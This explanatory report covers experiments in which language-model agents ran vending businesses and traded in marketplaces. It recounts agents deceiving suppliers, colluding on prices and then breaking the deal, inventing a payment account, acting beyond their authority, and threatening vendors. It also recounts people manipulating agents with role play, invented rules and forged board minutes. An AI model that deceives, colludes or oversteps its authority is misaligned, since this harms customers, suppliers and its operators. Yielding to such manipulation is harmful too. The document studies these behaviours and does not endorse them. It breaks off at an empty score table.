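# Evidence from language-model agents running shops and trading in simulated marketplaces

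## The experiments and what counts as exploitation

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works through a long job by itself with tools such as email, web search and price setting. Since early 2025 researchers have put such agents in charge of small shops, simulated vending machines and marketplaces where agents buy and sell on people's behalf. The earliest experiments tested whether a model could run a simple business coherently for months. Because a shop has customers, suppliers and competitors, the same experiments also help show whether an agent left alone to trade cheats the parties it deals with or is cheated by them. The same agent could do both, for example by lying to a wholesaler and giving stock away to a persuasive customer.

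### How a trading agent works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes about the simplest agent design that can run a business. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. Their simulation gives an agent $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent runs in a loop. On each turn, the model receives text containing its instructions and recent history, and writes its next action. The program then carries out that action and adds the result to the history.

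On a typical morning, the agent receives a message listing the previous day's sales and any new email. Suppose the email contains a wholesaler's price list. The agent checks its money balance, looks up the account number in its notes, and then calls a tool to send an email ordering a number of cans, with the delivery address and the account to charge. The tool returns its result as text. The simulated clock advances by five minutes to five hours, depending on the tool, and the agent chooses its next action. Once it has nothing left to do, it can skip to the next day. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent tells a subordinate agent, which stands in for a human helper, to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash.

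An agent gets its goal from the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before it starts. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office. According to its system prompt, the model owned a vending machine, had the task of generating profits, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee. The excerpt that Anthropic published has no rule about honesty, refunds or the treatment of suppliers. When a prompt doesn't cover such matters, the agent's conduct has to come from the model's training.

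A model remembers earlier turns only through the text it is given, and its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is limited. Backlund and Petersson set the window at 30,000 tokens in most runs (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, filled it after 51 simulated days on average, and each new message then pushed out an old one. The agent can therefore also keep notes in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, and a database that it can search by meaning. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper note-keeping tools for the same reason, since the full history of the shop would not have fit in the window.

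Notes help only if the agent reads them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every simulated day and never retrieved one. Luna, an agent that has run a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs since April 2026, lost track of a staff attendance policy it had written itself, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Such lapses make cheating harder to judge, because forgetting can look exactly like bad faith. An agent that agrees to one price in March and insists on another in June may be lying, or the agreement may have dropped out of its context window. The notes and messages around the decision sometimes show which it was.

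### The experiments

In the first Vending-Bench, a language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' emails, using facts about real companies that the program fetches from the web. A formula simulates the customers. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity (how sharply demand falls as the price rises). The program then adjusts for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer. Because the agent cannot lie to these simulated customers or be asked by them for a discount, this version could reveal little about how an agent treats its customers.

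Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* (November 2025) runs for a simulated year and scores the agent on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, the new version added adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Each addition gives the agent a chance to cheat or be cheated. A further version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents with competing machines at one location and lets them email, trade with and pay one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers a recent round in which each model ran the business alone six times, and then all three competed in four Arena games.

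In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in a real office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator and some baskets of goods with a self-checkout, and the agent took requests from Anthropic employees over Slack, a workplace messaging service. The customers and their payments were real, but the supply side was partly staged. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool could not reach the outside world. In November 2025 a later version went to a newsroom, where the customers were journalists. One of them wrote an account that the Greek news outlet To Vima carried.

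The other two experiments put agents on both sides of the sale. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which one set of agents shops for consumers and another set sells for restaurants or building contractors. A buying agent can search, send messages, receive offers and pay. The larger market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all of them invented, and in some runs the researchers planted fake credentials or hidden instructions in the sellers' descriptions. They score each purchase in dollars:

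utility = V × F − P

P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the consumer asked for, and 0 otherwise. V is the value of a successful purchase to the consumer, set at twice the average price of the items. If the items in an order cost $20 on average, V is $40. A suitable restaurant that charges $18 then leaves the consumer $22 better off, while one that charges the same but lacks the requested outdoor seating leaves the consumer $18 worse off. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all completed purchases. It measures the loss from a bad purchase exactly, but cannot by itself show whether a seller deceived the buyer or the buyer was careless.

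In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained over people's own belongings. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and in what bargaining style. Each person's answers became their agent's system prompt. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting their owners. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants exchanged goods for only one market, an all-Opus one, and learned which it was after completing a survey about all four.

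| Experiment | Date | Who ran it | Money | Counterparties | Goal given to the agent | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | February 2025; version 2, November 2025 | Andon Labs | Simulated | Suppliers written by a language model; simulated customers | Run the business at a profit; in version 2, make as much money as possible in a year | Net worth; in version 2, final bank balance |
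| Vending-Bench Arena | Rounds during 2026 | Andon Labs | Simulated | As above, plus rival agents at the same location | Make money in competition with the other machines | Final bank balance; messages between agents |
| Project Vend | Spring 2025; newsroom trial from November 2025 | Anthropic, with Andon Labs | Real | Office staff, later journalists; a staged wholesaler | Generate profits and avoid bankruptcy | The shop's net value over time; record of its conduct |
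| Magentic Marketplace | October 2025 | Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft | Simulated | Agents selling for invented businesses | Meet all of the consumer's requirements at the lowest price | Consumer welfare; choices among sellers |
| Project Deal | December 2025 | Anthropic | Real in one market of four | Agents of other employees | Buy and sell as the owner's interview directed | Deals, prices, participants' ratings |

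Most of these organisations have a stake in how the results look. Anthropic makes the Claude models and tested them on its own staff in both of its projects. Andon Labs works closely with Anthropic, ranks Anthropic's models against those of competitors, and has its own commercial plans. News Anyway describes it as a startup backed by the startup investor Y Combinator. It owns the shop that Luna runs, and in September 2026 it launched Pion, a platform on which outside customers can let agents run whole companies. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report on the launch, says that Anthropic used findings from the Arena when training a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, has publicly made large claims for the technology. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told a conference that full replacement of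 people was zero years away for a vending business and perhaps two for a company like Walmart.

It is unclear which way these interests would bias the results. A firm that offers AI-run companies gains when agents look competent, while a firm that evaluates AI safety gets attention when they misbehave. The more practical worry is that Andon Labs designs the vending simulations, runs the models in them and publishes the account of what they did. Epoch AI's page takes its scores from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it is not an independent check. Microsoft's researchers released their marketplace as open-source software, so anyone can rerun it to check their figures.

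### Exploiting and being exploited

Exploitation means gaining value by deceit, a broken promise, collusion or abuse of another party's need. In a small example from the Andon Labs round of September 2026, GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, kept goods it had not paid for. Honest hard bargaining does not count. For example, telling a supplier that another wholesaler charges less is exploitation only if the agent invented the quote. A reader of the logs can usually check whether the quote existed without having to judge what the model intended.

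An agent is exploited when a counterparty presses, flatters or deceives it into giving up value that a competent trader would have kept. In Project Vend, for example, employees on Slack talked the shopkeeper into handing out discount codes. Losses that no counterparty caused, such as those from stocking drinks nobody wants, do not count as exploitation.

An agent can be a pushover without anyone exploiting it. Employees talked the agent running an office vending machine into giving discounts, which most people wouldn't call exploitation. An agent can also do badly against a better bargainer when neither side lies or applies pressure, as might happen in Project Deal when one side has a stronger model. This disadvantages the person with the weaker agent and may deserve a remedy, but it isn't cheating. Andon Labs uses a broader category. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes monitoring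 real vending machines for "misbehavior" of any kind, including power-seeking and inappropriate emails as well as scamming customers.

### Three harms with different victims

Lies to suppliers, avoided refunds, coordinated prices and broken deals each hurt different people, but news reports on the Arena tend to group them under one word. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) treats both lies to suppliers and broken price agreements as dirty play. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* lists avoided refunds and coordinated prices together as tricks. The headline of Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also puts collusion and broken deals together.

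When an agent cheats a customer or a supplier, the other party to the sale loses money. For example, a customer never gets a promised refund, or a wholesaler cuts its price because of a made-up quote.

In price-fixing, by contrast, sellers who should be competing form a cartel, agreeing to keep their prices up. They need not lie to anyone, and each can keep its word to the others. The harm falls on customers, who pay higher prices and had no part in the agreement.

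Breaking a price-fixing agreement hurts the other members of the cartel, who lose sales because they kept their prices up. Customers may gain from it, but a small undercut does them little good unless it sets off a price war. According to TechCrunch's account of a case from the Arena, which Reece (2026) quotes, the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately set its own price at $2.14. At the agreed minimum, the margin was 65 cents a bottle, some of which competition would probably have removed. Sol's customers saved one cent against the cartel price, while anyone who bought from the other machines paid the full $2.15 for as long as their operators believed the deal was holding.

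Sol made a promise and immediately broke it, which is still evidence about honesty. But counting only broken agreements would rank an agent that joined the cartel and stuck to it above one that joined and undercut it, even though the first may well have cost customers more. In its September 2026 post, Andon Labs reports collusion among the three models separately from their deception of suppliers.

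## Real customers against an AI shopkeeper in Project Vend

Customers in Project Vend could ask the agent for a discount, unlike the simulated customers in the first Vending-Bench. Anthropic reports that the Project Vend customers tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it.

In June 2025 Anthropic published its account of the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the office shop for about a month under the nickname Claudius. The system prompt set a goal of making profits and gave practical limits, such as about ten items per machine slot and about thirty of each product in storage. Anthropic also told the agent that it could sell more unusual goods than snacks and drinks. The published part of the prompt includes no discount policy and doesn't list whose instructions the agent should follow.

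Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business* transcribes an Anthropic video in which staff describe an order for Swedish sweets. An employee messages the agent on Slack, and the agent searches the web, emails wholesalers and quotes a price. If the employee accepts, the agent places the order, and people from Andon Labs collect the sweets and load them into the shop. The agent then tells the customer to come and pay. The wholesaler was really Andon Labs, so in this phase customers tried to cheat the agent but suppliers did not. Customers could reopen the price even after the agent had quoted it.

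The agent did some of this work well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. When an employee suggested taking advance orders for special items, it announced a service for them. It also refused to sell dangerous goods. TIME reports that employees tried and failed to get it to sell methamphetamine, and Lewis-Kraus writes in the New Yorker article *What Is Claude?* that it politely turned down a request for broadswords and flails. But the agent gave way easily on price.

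### What the office customers got out of the agent

Employees asked for discount codes on Slack, and the agent handed out many of them. Other customers then cited those codes and persuaded it to lower prices it had already quoted. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that the agent often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as a customer's complaint that a colleague had a code and he didn't.

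Some customers made up reasons for a discount. One employee claimed to be Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer" and persuaded the agent to create a code that gave the employee's followers 10% off. When somebody bought an expensive item and mentioned the code, the agent gave the supposed influencer a free tungsten cube. More employees then claimed to be influencers or found other reasons to get a coupon. Lewis-Kraus reports that staff also invented their own codes, and that one worker got 100% off. The agent's gifts to customers ranged from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

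Another trick exploited the limits of the agent's memory. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* interviews Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests the company's models. He said that one of his team members got $200 out of the agent by telling it that it had already committed to a discount. A human shopkeeper would usually know whether he had made such a promise, but the agent could not be sure once a conversation had left its context window. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of the first phase.

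The false influencer and the false promise were deception, while the complaints about fairness were pressure. Many customers may simply have asked for a discount and received one. Anthropic does not report how much of the losses came from each.

What a discount costs the shop depends on the item's margin, the share of the price left over after paying for the goods. If an item has price p and margin m, the shop paid (1 − m)p for it. A discount of d reduces the customer's payment to (1 − d)p, so

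profit = (1 − d)p − (1 − m)p = (m − d)p

The whole discount therefore comes out of the margin. Anthropic doesn't report margins for the first phase, but in the second phase the shop had a rule against pricing below a 50% margin. The table below applies two of the agent's discounts to a $10 item at that margin and at lower ones.

| Margin | Cost to the shop | Profit at full price | Profit with the 10% code | Profit with a 25% discount |
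|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 | $2.50 |
| 30% | $7.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| 25% | $7.50 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $0.00 |
| 15% | $8.50 | $1.50 | $0.50 | −$1.00 |

Even at a 50% margin, a 25% discount halves the profit. An item that cost the shop $5 and normally sells for $10 earns $2.50 instead of $5, so the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same amount. Giving one away loses the shop $5, which cancels the profit on two discounted sales. People also use "margin" loosely to mean a markup on cost. With a 50% markup, the $10 item would have cost the shop $6.67, and the discounted sale would earn 83 cents.

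The 25% column matches the discount the agent offered to Anthropic employees. One of them asked whether this made sense when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". A staff discount can pay for itself if it brings in people who would otherwise stay away, but if every employee claimed this one, average takings would fall by 24.75% (0.99 × 25%), nearly the same as cutting every price by a quarter. The agent called the employee's objection an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

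The largest loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, colleagues joined in, and the agent ordered about 40. According to TIME, it sold most of them at a loss. Anthropic says this happened because the agent quoted prices to eager customers without finding out what the cubes cost. Lewis-Kraus writes that the cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April.

The shop's loss on the cubes that day was more than half of the month's total, whichever final figure is used. TIME reports that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. AI Weirdness' *When a chatbot runs your store* describes Anthropic's graph as showing a decline from $1,000, a slow recovery from $850 to $900, and then a sharp drop to $750. A 17% fall from $900 is about $150, which matches that last drop.

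Exploitation doesn't explain all of that. The customers' enthusiasm pushed the agent towards buying cubes, and some people probably used discount codes to get theirs for less. But the agent set the prices itself. A customer who accepts a low quote hasn't pressured or deceived anybody, even if he suspects that the seller has miscalculated.

### Mistakes that no customer caused

One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online in the United States. The agent replied it would keep the request in mind for future decisions. The sale would have made $85 before delivery and labour, more than two-fifths of the roughly $200 the shop lost in the month. The agent also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept selling it at that price after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price in response to high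 demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin.

For a time the agent told customers to pay through Venmo, a payment app, into an account it had invented. (Lewis-Kraus writes that the agent itself sent payments to such an account, but Anthropic's own report says that it gave the details to customers.) Anthropic treats the episode as a hallucination, a false statement that a model makes with confidence, though a human seller who knowingly did the same might be committing fraud. The agent had nothing to gain from money that never reached the shop.

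On 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that she didn't exist, the agent replied irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. It claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, the agent tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff.

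The agent recovered after working out that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting with security, which never took place, where it learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, but admits that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive. For example, the company had told the agent that its messages were emails when they were actually sent through Slack.

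Nobody tricked the agent into any of this or gained by it, but it is relevant to how the agent dealt with cheats because it shows the agent suspecting the wrong people. The agent accepted a legal influencer with followers at the vending machine but turned on the firm that restocked its shelves. It had made a similar mistake in a simulation run before the shop opened. According to CBS News, the agent decided to close its business after ten days without a sale, saw that the $2 daily fee was still coming out of its account, and drafted a cybercrime report to the FBI. In Anthropic's video, a member of the project team says that they had misjudged how bad the agents were at spotting anything weird.

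The agent told its customers untrue things, and the payment account it invented could have cost them money. But neither Anthropic nor the journalists who covered the first phase describe it lying to a customer to make a profit.

### A better shop with new weaknesses

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7. The business gained a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item in stock, compare suppliers' prices in a web browser, and record orders and dealings with each customer in customer-relationship software. Payment links let it collect money before ordering an unusual item, so customers could no longer refuse to pay after the shop had bought what they requested. Anthropic also made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting,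 and put a second agent over it as chief executive.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and staff say in the company's video that the shop made a modest amount of money in this phase. Customers started to complain about high prices. Graham showed CBS News a message from an employee who had just paid $15 for 120 grams of Swedish Fish sweets. The buyer knew the price was steep and could have bought them elsewhere.

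The better results don't show how much harder the agent had become to exploit. Anthropic kept changing the set-up and says there was no clear boundary between the phases. It also says employees had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which would reduce the discounts it gave even if it were just as gullible. People were also still checking its purchases, because Anthropic had deliberately not given it a way to pay for goods without a human.

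Employees who got bored with coupons tried other schemes. Some tried to buy gold bars from the shop below the market price. Gold has a public price and is easy to resell, so a buyer could have kept most of the discount as profit. Anthropic reports no successful sale. Others persuaded the agent to end every message with a particular emoji or sign-off. The agent also nearly made a contract for onions that US law forbids.

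One group of employees got further by interfering with a vote. The agent was holding a vote on a name for its new chief-executive agent, and an employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and the agent believed this without evidence. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". The agent confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had been elected to run the business. The people overseeing the project had to take back control.

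Nobody seems to have made money from being accepted as the agent's boss, but it could have led to much larger losses than a discount code. Someone in that position can order the agent to change every price in the shop, while a code lowers the price of one purchase.

The agent also tried to use authority it didn't have. When an employee reported seeing people take goods without paying, it offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed off after another member of staff explained that it had no power to hire anyone. The agent apparently hadn't considered the law, and because the employee was already well paid, the offer didn't exploit a worker's need for money.

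### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic handed the shop to journalists, partly because its own staff had slowed their attempts to break it. Joanna Stern wrote about the trial in the Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), which To Vima reprinted. The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator attached and a touchscreen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so the shop relied on customers' honesty and a security camera that Stern fixed to the top. She received deliveries, stocked the shelves and logged the inventory. The agent started with $1,000, and the journalists tested two versions of it over three weeks.

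| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Time in use | About a week | The rest of the three weeks |
| Purchases | A person had to approve each one | The agent could place orders of up to $80 by itself |
| Supervising agent | None | A chief-executive agent |
| What broke it | A long role play and an invented company rule | Forged company papers |

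At first only a handful of colleagues could talk to the agent, and it was strict. It wrote that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions, and it explained why an office vending machine should not sell cigarettes. Stern then opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, the investigations reporter Katherine Long, spent hours trying to convince the agent that it was a 1962 Soviet vending machine in the basement of Moscow State University. After more than 140 messages, the agent announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", a two-hour experiment in which everything in the machine would be free.

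The giveaway was supposed to end that day, but Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, got the agent to extend it. He told the agent that it had broken a Journal rule, which he had made up, about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and he demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent set every price to zero, even though breaking such a rule would have been no reason to stop charging.

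Around the same time, somebody persuaded the agent to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". It also agreed to buy a live betta fish and bottles of wine. All of these arrived and went to staff for free. The agent offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray and, despite its earlier refusal, cigarettes. It told one of Stern's colleagues that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found her looking for it.

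Stern writes that the agent was more than $1,000 in the red by this point, but the article's headline puts the loss at "hundreds of dollars". The newspaper later returned the PlayStation, which may explain the difference. The agent was also not solely responsible for the purchases, because Stern had to approve whatever its first version bought. If that rule applied to the PlayStation, she could have stopped the order, but she was there to see what the agent would do and had little reason to intervene.

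The second version at first rejected requests for price cuts and special stock. Long then came back with a PDF describing the business as a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware, whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She added forged minutes of a board meeting that named colleagues in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief-executive agent's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit.

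The shopkeeping agent warned the supervising agent that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like an attempt at fraud. The supervisor replied that Long had to get one of four named people to confirm that the meeting had taken place, and that the shopkeeper should ignore the minutes until then. Stern doesn't say that any of the four confirmed it. After more discussion, the supervisor accepted the board's decision anyway, and everything became free again.

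The agents identified the forgery and chose a reasonable way to check it but didn't stick to their conclusion, so simple gullibility doesn't explain the result. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the context window may have filled with instructions and conversations, which would make it easier for an agent to lose track of its goals and earlier decisions. Graham told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the Claude models ordinary customers use, so the newsroom results may overstate how easily somebody could do the same to a commercial version.

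The three weeks are a poor test of the newer model against the older one. The Wall Street Journal ran each version only once, and the second faced journalists who had already had a week's practice. The second version also had a supervisor and more freedom to spend. It took forged documents to beat the newer model, but Long might have beaten it with another role play if she had tried one first.

### Was training for helpfulness to blame?

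Anthropic mainly attributes the concessions to Claude's training as a helpful assistant. In its first report, the company speculated that this training made the agent far too willing to grant requests immediately. After the second phase, it suspected the same cause behind many of the remaining problems and said the models had made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. An assistant usually does well by giving people what they ask for, but a shopkeeper has to weigh a customer's requests against the interests of the business, which no one else in the conversation represents.

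The discounts fit this account quite well. The agent made concessions to people who did little more than complain about fairness. It also went back to offering discounts after agreeing that they made no commercial sense, as one would expect if its habits from training were stronger than the plan it had just announced. But this could equally have been a failure of memory, since the agent may no longer have had access to its pricing decision.

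An excessive wish to please doesn't explain everything the agent did. The agent passed up the chance to buy the Irn-Bru, which would have pleased the customer and made a large profit. It didn't lower the price of the Coke Zero, which would have pleased customers too, and it invented a payment account. It also refused requests for drugs and weapons in Anthropic's office. A narrower version of the explanation is more plausible, in which training taught the model to refuse requests that could hurt someone but gave it no comparable reason to refuse when only a shop's profits were at stake. But even this doesn't easily explain the newsroom, where the agent ended up offering to buy stun guns and cigarettes.

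Forged authority is a different problem from eagerness to please. Barry and Long told the agent that it was subject to a rule or a board, and it obeyed. A model that follows its operator's instructions needs some way to tell who the operator is, and nothing in the reports suggests that the agent had one. Making the agent less eager to please might stop it from handing out coupons without helping it to recognise a false board resolution, and in the second newsroom trial even recognising the forgery wasn't enough.

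Poor tools can explain much of the money lost in the first phase. Anthropic thinks many of the mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding, meaning the prompts, tools and procedures around the model. The agent could not reliably see its costs when it priced the cubes, which were the largest loss. Most of the loss-making weeks went away later, when the agent could see its costs and had to research a product before quoting a price. The newer models were also helpful assistants, and Anthropic had not trained any of them specifically to run a shop. Clearer prompts also reduced the unwise discounts. If training for helpfulness was the cause, ordinary instructions could partly correct its effect.

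Better tools helped much less against people who set out to deceive the agent, as the false election and the forged minutes showed. Anthropic similarly says that the improved agent did business well with people acting in good faith but could still be exploited by its more adversarial testers. This is probably the best evidence for the helpfulness explanation, because the weakness persisted after changes that fixed much of the bookkeeping. But Anthropic didn't test that explanation, which would require running the same shop with a model trained to bargain for its owner, or at least changing one thing at a time.

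The customers were also unusual. Anthropic's employees know how language models work and treated the shop as a game. The journalists were experienced at getting people to talk, and the company had invited them to cause as much trouble as they could. People in both offices risked only their time by trying to exploit the shop, and they had a good story to tell if they succeeded. Few ordinary customers would send a shop 140 messages to get free crisps, and those who did would have to consider whether the shop might ban them.

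The rate at which these customers fooled the agent is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary shop. It is better evidence of what determined attackers can do, and a few of them may be enough to harm a shop that trades online. One employee started the run on influencer discounts, and Barry made the entire stock free for everybody with one false rule. The number of customers may itself have made the agent perform worse. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said in June 2026 that an agent is very good with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred requests in parallel (Fortune, 2026). The newsroom agent started to become less disciplined after the channel grew from a handful of people to nearly 70.

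These explanations cannot be checked against a human shopkeeper's results, because nobody gave a human the same refrigerator, $1,000 and the same colleagues for a month. When Anthropic wrote that the agent underperformed a human manager, it was comparing the agent with what one would expect of such a person. A new employee might well have given discounts to people he saw at lunch every day, and might have obeyed a convincing note from the board. He would probably have stopped replying before Long's 140th message, but the agent kept replying, so she could try as many times as she wanted.

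## Suppliers and customers in the vending-machine simulation

The vending simulation has a human result for comparison. Backlund and Petersson had one participant run the business through a chat window for five hours, with the same instructions and tools as the models and no other knowledge of the task. The participant turned the starting $500 into $844. Only two of the nine models in the same paper did better on average. Researchers can also give every model the same simulated business several times, which they could not do in the office or the newsroom.

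### The first version and its delivery problem

The first version of the simulation, from February 2025, had no dishonest wholesalers. Any wholesaler with a real email address answered enquiries and delivered what the agent ordered. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, for up to 2,000 messages a run. They scored each model on the net worth of its business, which included cash, takings still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

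Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and GPT-4o finished with less than it started with. GPT-4o mini sold 473 items to the human's 344, but priced them too low and made less money.

The failures usually began with a mistake about a delivery. Each order confirmation gave an expected arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed that the goods had come and told its subordinate agent to stock the machine. Sometimes the goods came later in the day, so the subordinate reported an error. The agents then looked for someone to help them or someone to blame, whereas a person would probably have checked the storage again in the afternoon. The Sonnet run that ended in a report to the FBI started this way. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same mistake and wrote that it was down to its last few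 dollars, when it still had about half of its starting money.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before its order arrived, and concluded that a vendor called Adrian Everett had charged it and sent nothing. Everett did deliver the order, but Haiku emailed him every day, at first giving him 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second's notice. In one email, Haiku demanded $30,926.50, made up of a $272.50 refund, $154 for 77 days of machine fees, and $30,500 for the destruction of the business.

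Haiku apparently believed its complaint and gained nothing from it, so this wasn't exploitation. A real supplier would still have had to deal with an abusive customer demanding more than a hundred times the price of the order.

The agents could also be too open with suppliers. In its best run, Sonnet emailed a vendor to order 60 cans of Red Bull at $1.95 each. It told the vendor that money was tight, that it had 46 cans left and sold six or seven a day, and that Red Bull was one of its top earners. The vendor could work out that Sonnet would run out in about a week. This did no harm in the first version of the simulation, but it would have helped a wholesaler who wanted to raise his price.

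Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that a full context window might explain why the newsroom agent lost track of its goals. Backlund and Petersson tested a similar explanation for the failures in their simulation and found little support for it. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window had filled, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window than a smaller one. The explanation could still hold for the newsroom, where journalists pressured the agent as well as filling its window with text, but the simulated agents could clearly fail without such pressure.

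### A year in Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs based many of the changes in version 2 on its experience with real vending machines. The agent plays Charles Paxton, an AI that runs an outdoor machine in San Francisco for a company called Vendings and Stuff. The company will give it no further help. The agent still starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2, so an agent that bought and sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row.

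The system prompt makes profit the primary goal and tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after one year. Unlike in the first version, goods still in storage at the end don't count toward the final score. A refund therefore lowers the score by the amount paid, unless it leads to more sales later.

To buy stock, the agent searches the web for wholesalers and emails them to ask about products and prices. Its inbox refreshes only overnight, so the machine may be empty while the agent haggles. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for sodas at $1.00 each. According to Andon Labs, the supplier refused, and Opus paid $1.35.

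After delivery, the agent moves the goods from storage into the machine. Card payments reach its account within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine.

Some suppliers in the simulation quote unreasonable prices, and others use bait and switch, attracting a buyer with one offer and then substituting a worse one. Even honest suppliers try to get the highest price they can. Deliveries can arrive late, and a supplier the agent trusts can go out of business, so the agent needs to have another one in mind.

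In its simplest form, the formula that Backlund and Petersson used for customers' purchases in the first version is

daily sales = normal sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price)

The program also adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and product variety, and having too many different products can cut a machine's sales by as much as half. It then adds some random variation, rounds the number, and limits it to the stock in the machine. Andon Labs lists similar influences on sales in version 2.

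Suppose a can of soda has a reference price of $2.50, normal sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price to $3.00, 20% above the reference, cuts sales by 30%, to seven cans a day. The table below compares an agent that buys the cans at $1.20 with one that buys them at $2.40. The demand figures are made up, but both costs come from the simulation. Opus 5.5 paid about $1.20 for a can of Coca-Cola in one run, and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, bought soda at $2.40 a can.

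| Price in the machine | Cans sold per day | Daily profit if a can costs $1.20 | Daily profit if a can costs $2.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 10 | $13.00 | $1.00 |
| $3.00 | 7 | $12.60 | $4.20 |
| $3.50 | 4 | $9.20 | $4.40 |

The second agent can recover some of its loss by charging more, but even its best result is only about a third of the first agent's. Charging $3.50 instead of $2.50 costs the first agent $3.80 a day, much less than it would lose by paying double for its stock. Andon Labs also finds that the best models get good prices from suppliers, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. These models also keep using their tools steadily throughout the year. Because wholesale prices matter so much, an agent has a strong reason to negotiate, and also a reason to lie while doing so.

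### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The score is the average final balance over several runs. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports a score of just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The other figures below come from Andon Labs.

| Model | Developer | Date | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
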